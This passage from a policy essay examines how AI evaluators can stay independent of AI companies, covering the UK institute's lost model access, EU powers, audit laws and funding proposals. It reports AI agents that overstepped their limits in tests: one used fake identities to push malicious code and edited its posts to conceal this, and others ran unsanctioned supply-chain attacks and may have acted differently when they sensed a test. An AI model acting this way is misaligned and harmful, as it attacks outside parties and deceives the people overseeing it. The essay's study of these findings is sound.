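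The process also may not be fully voluntary. In June, Anthropic cut off access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a Commerce Department directive. That month the administration also asked OpenAI to limit a release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* describes another dispute, over government approval of the partners who may use the companies' restricted models. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

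A company that fears such orders is unlikely to refuse an American review. CAISI's access may therefore be more secure than its agreements alone would make it, but the pressure comes from the administration and could end if policy changes. Britain cannot put comparable pressure on American companies.

### How the UK institute lost access in September

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, with relaxed safeguards and for approved partners only. It gave similar American organisations access to the model but did not submit it to AISI. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that only a set of US organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend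 access to other partners, including foreign ones, as quickly as possible.

Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that the news raised fears in Britain that Washington alone would review the most advanced models. On the same day, Anthropic promised METR "wide-ranging access", which would give a nonprofit more access than a government institute.

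On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure US systems first, and justified the request by saying "they're American companies", according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Two days before the report, the companies had launched three more models: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, called the request the second blow to the institute that month.

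The official also said this had been US policy for every new frontier model. Yet AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) has sections on the institute's evaluations. American officials may have finished with Astra early or applied the policy unevenly. Anthropic also had particular reason to be careful because the government had restricted its models in June.

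The British government lobbied Washington, and on 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Narayan confirmed the next day that the institute would keep its early access. He was "very confident" that it could test the latest models, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

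The institute has since published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so it can evidently still get that company's newest models. It is less clear whether Anthropic ever handed over Mythos 5.1.

AISI's budget and staff did not change, and no company is known to have objected to its findings. It still lost access to models because a foreign government could influence the companies that granted it. A contract between AISI and Anthropic might not have prevented this, since the US government had already shown in June that it could restrict foreigners' use of Anthropic's models.

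### Results the companies might not welcome

A month before Mythos 5.1 came out, the institute published a report that embarrassed Anthropic and OpenAI. In a routine cybersecurity test that began on 25 July, AI agents took unauthorised actions on the real internet in 10 of 122 runs. The institute recorded 19 such incidents, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *英国AI安全机构披露：Anthropic与OpenAI模型在安全测试中失控* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

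In the worst case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project. It researched the project's human reviewers and used several fake identities to pressure them to approve the code. When they questioned it, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. A reviewer noticed the code and rejected it. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the companies' safety filters, and it acknowledged in the report that its own test design had contributed to what happened.

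Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 four weeks later, but there is no evidence that it did so in retaliation. The White House's request also covered OpenAI, and Anthropic had responded to the report by working with the institute to investigate the incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in October both concluded that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because the models detected that they were being tested. The disagreement was public, and it was an important one for a company selling the newer models.

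The institute published another adverse finding on 28 September, while the White House's request was still in force. It had asked GPT-6 Astra to complete a cybersecurity test in a fully simulated environment. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked outside software projects without permission more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026) reports that it completed such attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

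In the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49 when the institute stated more plainly that anything not listed was out of bounds. The institute also warned that Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. These details make the finding less damaging to OpenAI, but a careful tester would report them about any model.

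The December findings are more dramatic, but they are weaker evidence of independence. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

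OpenAI had already rated both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on its scale, and the institute said its results supported that rating. The publicity may have been unwelcome, but OpenAI had little reason to suppress a finding that confirmed its own judgment. A harder test of the institute's independence would be a result showing that a company had rated its model too low shortly before a planned release.

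The September finding comes closer to that, but readers still can't tell whether OpenAI had a right to review the report or remove anything from it, because they don't have the terms on which the institute got the model.

### Compulsory access under the EU's AI Act

The European Commission can demand access to models, while AISI has to request it. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model if a company's documents are not enough to judge whether it is obeying the law. It may also do so to investigate "systemic risks", the large-scale dangers associated with the most capable models. It can appoint independent experts and require access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code.

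If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but these enforcement powers started only on 2 August 2026. They have been in force for four months, which is too short to judge how well they work against a company that resists.

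Legal power would have been of limited help with Mythos 5.1. The Act covers models that a company places on the EU market, and a model available only to selected American organisations would probably fall outside it. A company could also delay a European launch to avoid an evaluation, although it would lose sales. Because the largest developers are American, the Commission might hesitate to use its strongest powers during a trade dispute with Washington.

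The Commission also needs the expertise to use its access. Adan and colleagues examined who did what in three joint testing exercises by an international network of government AI institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. They give the EU's AI Office as an example of a participant that ran tests others had designed. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks for one exercise but has no documented role in running the models. These exercises took place before the Commission's enforcement powers began, so they can't show what it could do now. But a body that relies on others to design its tests has limited control over what it finds, even if it can force a company to open its systems.

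### Dependence on ministers

A government that pays for an institute can also change what the institute looks for. In February 2025 British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day they announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore using the company's AI in public services. Nobody has shown that the partnership affected any test. But ministers who want a company's investment or technology have a reason to avoid quarrels with it, as the University of Toronto had when it was negotiating a donation from Apotex.

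In the United States the changes have been more abrupt. The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute in 2025, and industry sources told The New York Times that it had been "sidelined". Axios reported that its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was pushed out in 2026 after four days, but did not give a reason. His successor knows how little protection the job offers, whereas an editor of The Times of London could at least appeal to the paper's independent directors.

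Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that CAISI's tests may be rigorous but are not independent of industry influence. She points to its voluntary agreements and to its description of itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government. She gives no example of a softened result, and the structure she describes can't show that there was one. CAISI's published evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek doesn't demonstrate independence either, because criticising a Chinese rival suits an administration that wants American companies to win. Only a published adverse finding about an American partner would show that CAISI can withstand pressure from both the companies and the White House.

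Ministers can also protect an institute, as Narayan did when he lobbied to get AISI's access back. A nonprofit would have struggled to do the same.

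## Proposed safeguards for AI evaluation and how they fare against the evidence

Reformers have proposed several ways to limit AI companies' control over their outside evaluators, from standards that evaluators adopt themselves to a compulsory fund that would hire them. American states have also begun to legislate. Illinois was the first to require outside audits of AI developers, but it lets each company choose and pay its auditor.

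### Standards for evaluators

In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for an independent test. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators should at least be able to ask a model any question, and ideally to examine its internal workings. They also need enough computing power to explore unexpected results, enough time to be thorough, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of the work. Time is a problem. Kalkar and colleagues report that developers have demanded "razor-thin" turnarounds.

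AEF-1 is less strict about money. SecureBio, which helped to write the standard and follows it, asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money from others. It discloses whether a company paid and never accepts funding that depends on the results. AEF-1 also keeps people off an evaluation if they or their immediate family own shares in the company. This rule doesn't cover other ties, such as a relative's seat on the company's board.

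SecureBio shows developers its reports before publication so they can identify confidential business information for removal. Developers may not remove results to hide poor performance or an unfavourable finding, and SecureBio tells readers whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. It also goes beyond AEF-1 by keeping some test questions entirely private, as Epoch promised to do with 50 FrontierMath problems.

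The weakness of AEF-1 is that it binds evaluators but not companies. A company that dislikes the terms can look for an evaluator who hasn't adopted them, as a drug company could take its protocol to a second ethics board.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. It would also require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and impose cooling-off periods on people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. Cooling-off periods make it harder for a company to influence an evaluator with the prospect of a job, which is how KPMG got confidential lists out of its own regulator. The paper also proposes a nonprofit, modelled on the PCAOB, that could take away an auditor's accreditation. On fees, it only calls for urgent work on alternatives to payment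 by the audited company.

Their paper also defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches current best practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. For now, a company could deceive even an honest auditor who has an excellent contract. The contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work if audits became routine, although contributors did not necessarily endorse every claim.

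### A compulsory fund

Kalkar and colleagues would take both the choice of evaluator and the payment away from the company. Their design would work roughly as follows.

1. Lawmakers decide which uses of AI need outside evaluation. A separate oversight body designates independent verification organisations (IVOs), each for particular kinds of work.
2. Companies pay fees in advance into a common fund, on a sliding scale that reflects the expected work.
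3. IVOs bid for an evaluation by submitting a test plan. A committee under the fund's administrator discards inadequate plans and compares the cost of the rest.
4. The chosen IVO asks the company for the evidence it needs. If they can't agree, an arbitration authority makes a binding decision.
5. The administrator pays the IVO as it completes agreed stages of the work, without seeing the findings. The IVO earns no more for a favourable result, or for finding more faults.
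6. The company responds to the findings and fixes what it can, and the IVO retests. A panel of other evaluators reviews technical disputes, and unresolved problems stay on the record.

An IVO could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company couldn't pass by withholding information. The fund would keep a reserve for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. Repeat tests matter because Gujarat's regulator kept random assignment but dropped the re-checks that could catch a dishonest auditor.

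The design is weaker on publication. The company and the oversight body would receive the full report, as would a regulator or court if the findings called for action. The public would get a statement of what the IVO tested, the overall result and its limitations, and anonymous findings pooled from many evaluations. That could easily be less evidence than METR published about Anthropic in November, and METR's Ajeya Cotra had already argued that a verdict alone makes it hard to spot an overly friendly evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how to protect secrets while letting evaluators substantiate their findings, and that many of the institutions in their plan do not exist.

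In September 2026, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh wrote a related proposal for the Federation of American Scientists. It called for a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund AI evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues cite their warning that evaluators who compete for a company's business have a reason to make it look good. A single body might be quicker to set up than several, but a company that gained influence over it could affect both who qualified as an evaluator and who got paid. Kalkar and colleagues reduce that risk by giving the fund's administrator separate governors, though it would still operate under the body that designates IVOs.

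### What the laws require

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 2028, developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of such models. It may have no financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, which can't depend on the results (McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). A strict reading of the ban on other financial interests could exclude a firm like Accenture, which runs a joint business group with Anthropic.

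But the auditor will want next year's audit too, and the company decides who gets it. Drivers in California and factories in Gujarat also had compulsory inspections by inspectors they chose, and both got many false passes.

The auditor assesses whether the company has complied with the act and whether its internal controls are adequate. One of the act's main requirements is that the company publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, so the auditor will partly be checking the company against standards the company wrote. The audit report must explain every departure from the act and recommend improvements.

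Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send a copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Levi and colleagues' wording suggests that the officials' copy is also redacted. The act also exempts some related information from freedom-of-information requests, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

Only the attorney general can enforce the act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which is 0.2% and 0.6% of revenue for the smallest company covered. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its turnover. The penalties that Levi and colleagues describe also fall on developers, so they don't increase what an auditor loses by approving something it shouldn't (L in the earlier arithmetic).

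California's SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, lets the state designate IVOs but does not require anyone to use them. By 2028 a state agency must publish criteria for designation and procedures for suspending or ending it, including over conflicts of interest. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets an IVO accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, as long as they don't depend on the results. Each IVO must report to the state every year on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. It may redact these reports but must explain what it removed and why, and keep the full versions for five years. The law does not require anyone to publish the assessments themselves.

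| Scheme | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | What becomes public | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | The company | The company or other funders | Methods, results, funding and the effect of redactions | Damage to the evaluator's reputation |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | The company, on standard terms | Undecided | A summary or redacted report | Loss of the auditor's accreditation |
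| Kalkar and colleagues' fund | The administrator | All covered companies, through the fund | A short statement and combined findings | Loss of the IVO's designation |
| Illinois SB 315 | The company | The company | A redacted report and summary | Fines on the company |
| California SB 813 | The company, if it wants an assessment | Usually the company | No duty to publish assessments | Loss of the IVO's designation |

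Connecticut passed a voluntary pilot in May 2026. Kalkar and colleagues report that the state can approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against state standards, and that a company that passes can use the result as evidence in its favour in a civil lawsuit. That benefit may persuade companies to volunteer, but it also gives them a reason to choose the IVO most likely to pass them. California courts may also consider an assessment but need not treat it as conclusive.

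At the federal level, the bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to undergo an assessment every six months by an IVO licensed through the Commerce Department. Licensing limits who may conduct assessments, but a company can still shop among the licensed firms unless somebody else assigns them. A discussion draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This would lower L and leave investors or victims with no claim against an evaluator who had unknowingly adopted the company's point of view.

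The EU is still working out how independent and how qualified outside evaluators should be. In June 2026 its AI Office invited experts to a workshop on the subject, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026).

### One contract, changed a term at a time

Suppose an AI company hires an evaluator to test an unreleased model for six weeks. The company picks the evaluator, pays $500,000 on delivery and may remove any non-public information from the report. The evaluator finds that the model sometimes hides its mistakes from the people supervising it. The six weeks and the $500,000 are invented. The remaining figures come from the earlier example, in which the evaluator has $2 million in future business at stake. Publishing the finding would cost the evaluator an expected $600,000, compared with $250,000 for suppressing it, so the evaluator leaves it out.

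Payment in advance temporarily removes the company's power to withhold renewal. If the company pays $1.5 million of that future business upfront and can't get it back, only $500,000 remains at risk. Publishing then has an expected cost of $150,000, so the evaluator publishes. Meta's Oversight Board supports this, since it published its harshest opinion while its funding was secure. But the effect fades as the money is spent, and advance payment does nothing for an unpaid evaluator such as METR, which could lose access but has no fees to lose.

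Under independent assignment, an administrator would choose the evaluator instead of the company. The chance that an evaluator loses the job on the next model because of a harsh report might then fall from 30% to 10%. Publishing would cost $200,000, again less than suppression. The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence for this change, although it combined assignment with re-checks and a fair fee. The chance would probably not fall to zero, because the company could still offer the evaluator other work.

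A right to report redactions leaves the company with power over publication but lets readers see when it uses that power. Readers need this because articles about drug trials rarely revealed the sponsor's power over publication. When METR used the right in November, a British parliamentary committee learned what to ask Anthropic for, but Anthropic refused to supply it. In the example, the right would change the evaluator's decision only if it raised the chance of discovery from 5% to more than 12%.

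An outside referee, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser, could overrule the company's redactions. The referee would read the full report and restore anything that was merely embarrassing. Apollo's terms already forbid OpenAI from removing material simply because it is unfavourable, and a referee could enforce that rule. The referee should check every redaction without waiting for a complaint, because one may never come. James Harding resigned as editor of the Times of London without any dispute reaching the paper's independent directors. An evaluator who hopes for another invitation may not complain either, and METR has admitted to setting a high bar for contesting redactions.

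If a regulator gets a copy of the full report, the company can keep a finding from the public but not from the officials who could act on it. The regulator's copy also makes later disclosure possible, but the regulator may keep quiet for years. In the Royal Bank of Scotland case, a parliamentary committee, not the regulator, released the full report. This safeguard works only against redaction, because the regulator will not see a finding that the evaluator has already dropped from its own draft.

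Even with all five changes, the company would still decide what to show evaluators and could still offer them jobs. Kalkar and colleagues' arbitration authority could order the company to hand over evidence that the IVO knows to ask for. Working inside the company with a right to search its systems would help evaluators find evidence they don't know to ask for. Cooling-off periods would reduce the influence of job offers but could discourage good people from becoming evaluators.

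### Scarce evaluators, secrets and cost

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped the 519 evaluations cited in 75 of the reports that developers publish about their models. Developers did 68% of the evaluations internally. About 166, or a little over two per report, involved outside organisations. The same few organisations appeared repeatedly, and in some cases the developer had helped to fund them. The count includes only evaluations that developers chose to cite.

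Assigning evaluators by lot does little to protect independence if only two organisations can do the work. Brundage et al. and Kalkar et al. would both let specialists form consortia, so that a team that knows biology but not cybersecurity could still take part. Kalkar et al. would also spend part of the fund on training and new entrants, and phase in requirements as methods improve. They suggest giving evaluators mock cases during their ordinary work without telling them which cases are tests. This would show whether a newcomer is competent and could reveal whether an established evaluator has become lenient.

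Waiting for a large supply of evaluators before requiring evaluations would probably be a mistake, because few people will train for work that nobody has to buy. A plan in Tech Policy Press cites TÜV, the German inspection bodies that began with steam boilers, and argues for creating trusted institutions before the first AI disaster. But requiring audits when there are too few competent auditors could produce many worthless certificates, so it makes sense to begin with the largest developers.

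Companies have good reason to worry about secrets, since a stolen model or a leaked training method could cost them billions, and a thief might misuse the model. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, supports secure outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the companies to decide when that is. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security specialists they hire to break into their systems. They suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises. Kalkar and colleagues would have the oversight body vet the IVO's staff and security, and penalise any IVO that mishandled a secret. These precautions weaken the case for letting the company alone decide what evaluators see, though they do not remove the risk.

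The cost of audits looks manageable for large developers. A hypothetical $2 million audit would take 0.4% of the revenue of the smallest company covered in Illinois. Auditing often enough is harder. Kalkar and colleagues say that a finding should apply only to the version tested, and that leading developers release a model about every two months. At that pace, a six-monthly assessment would cover about one release in three, and an annual one about one in six. Kalkar and colleagues also want to evaluate businesses that only use AI, such as a school with an AI tutor. Because the cost could outweigh the benefit for these businesses, they would require evaluation only where the risk justifies it.

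### Capture of the fund or the licensing body

If companies can't choose their evaluators, they have more reason to influence whoever does. Kalkar and colleagues propose keeping companies and IVOs off the administrator's governing body, having a publicly accountable body approve its budget, and publishing an annual audit of its accounts. These safeguards may not be enough if the industry can still negotiate over the fees, as American drug companies do with the FDA.

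AI companies already help write the rules. California's law requires the working groups that advise on IVO standards to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. In Illinois, late amendments clarified auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of proprietary information. The amendments addressed concerns raised by Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency and the group Secure AI, according to the local news outlet Rewind 93.5.

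None of this proves capture, and rules written without engineers might be unworkable. Companies could give technical advice without voting on the criteria, as Kalkar and colleagues propose for when the fund invites bids. Publishing each company's proposed wording alongside the final text would also let outsiders see who had asked for what.

The government could capture the system too. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, the Commerce Department would license the evaluators. The department also houses CAISI, whose director left in 2026 after four days in the job. An evaluator whose licence depends on that department may avoid findings that embarrass the administration, such as a serious fault in a model the government uses. A licensing body with fixed terms for its members and its own income would be safer, though Congress could still abolish it.

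### Whether companies act on the findings

An independent evaluation does little good if the company ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dated March 2023 to August 2026. The team classed 211 as adverse and possibly hazardous by the standards of developers' own safety policies, and 179 met its criteria for significant risk.

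For 154 of those 179 findings (86%), the team found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if it was a particular fix, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, that the company had publicly linked to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% may overstate the share of findings that companies ignored, because the study counts a quiet fix as no response. A company may fix a fault quietly to avoid bad publicity or because describing a new safeguard would help attackers. Some of the 154 faults may therefore no longer exist, but outsiders can't tell which ones, and evaluators can't confirm unannounced repairs.

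A duty to respond publicly to evaluators' recommendations, like the one Meta has towards its Oversight Board, would help prevent them from being ignored and cost little. Kalkar and colleagues would go further by having the independent verification organization (IVO) retest each fix. Illinois auditors must recommend improvements, but the penalties Levi and colleagues list are for failures such as a missing audit or report, not for ignoring a recommendation.

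Requiring companies to respond to adverse findings may not be enough without a regulator willing to punish them, since accurate audits in Gujarat reduced pollution mainly at the plants most likely to face penalties. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a bill that Anthropic has floated in Congress would let the government act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk", such as an AI-enabled attack that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Under such a law, a company could leave most adverse findings unanswered without risking a penalty.
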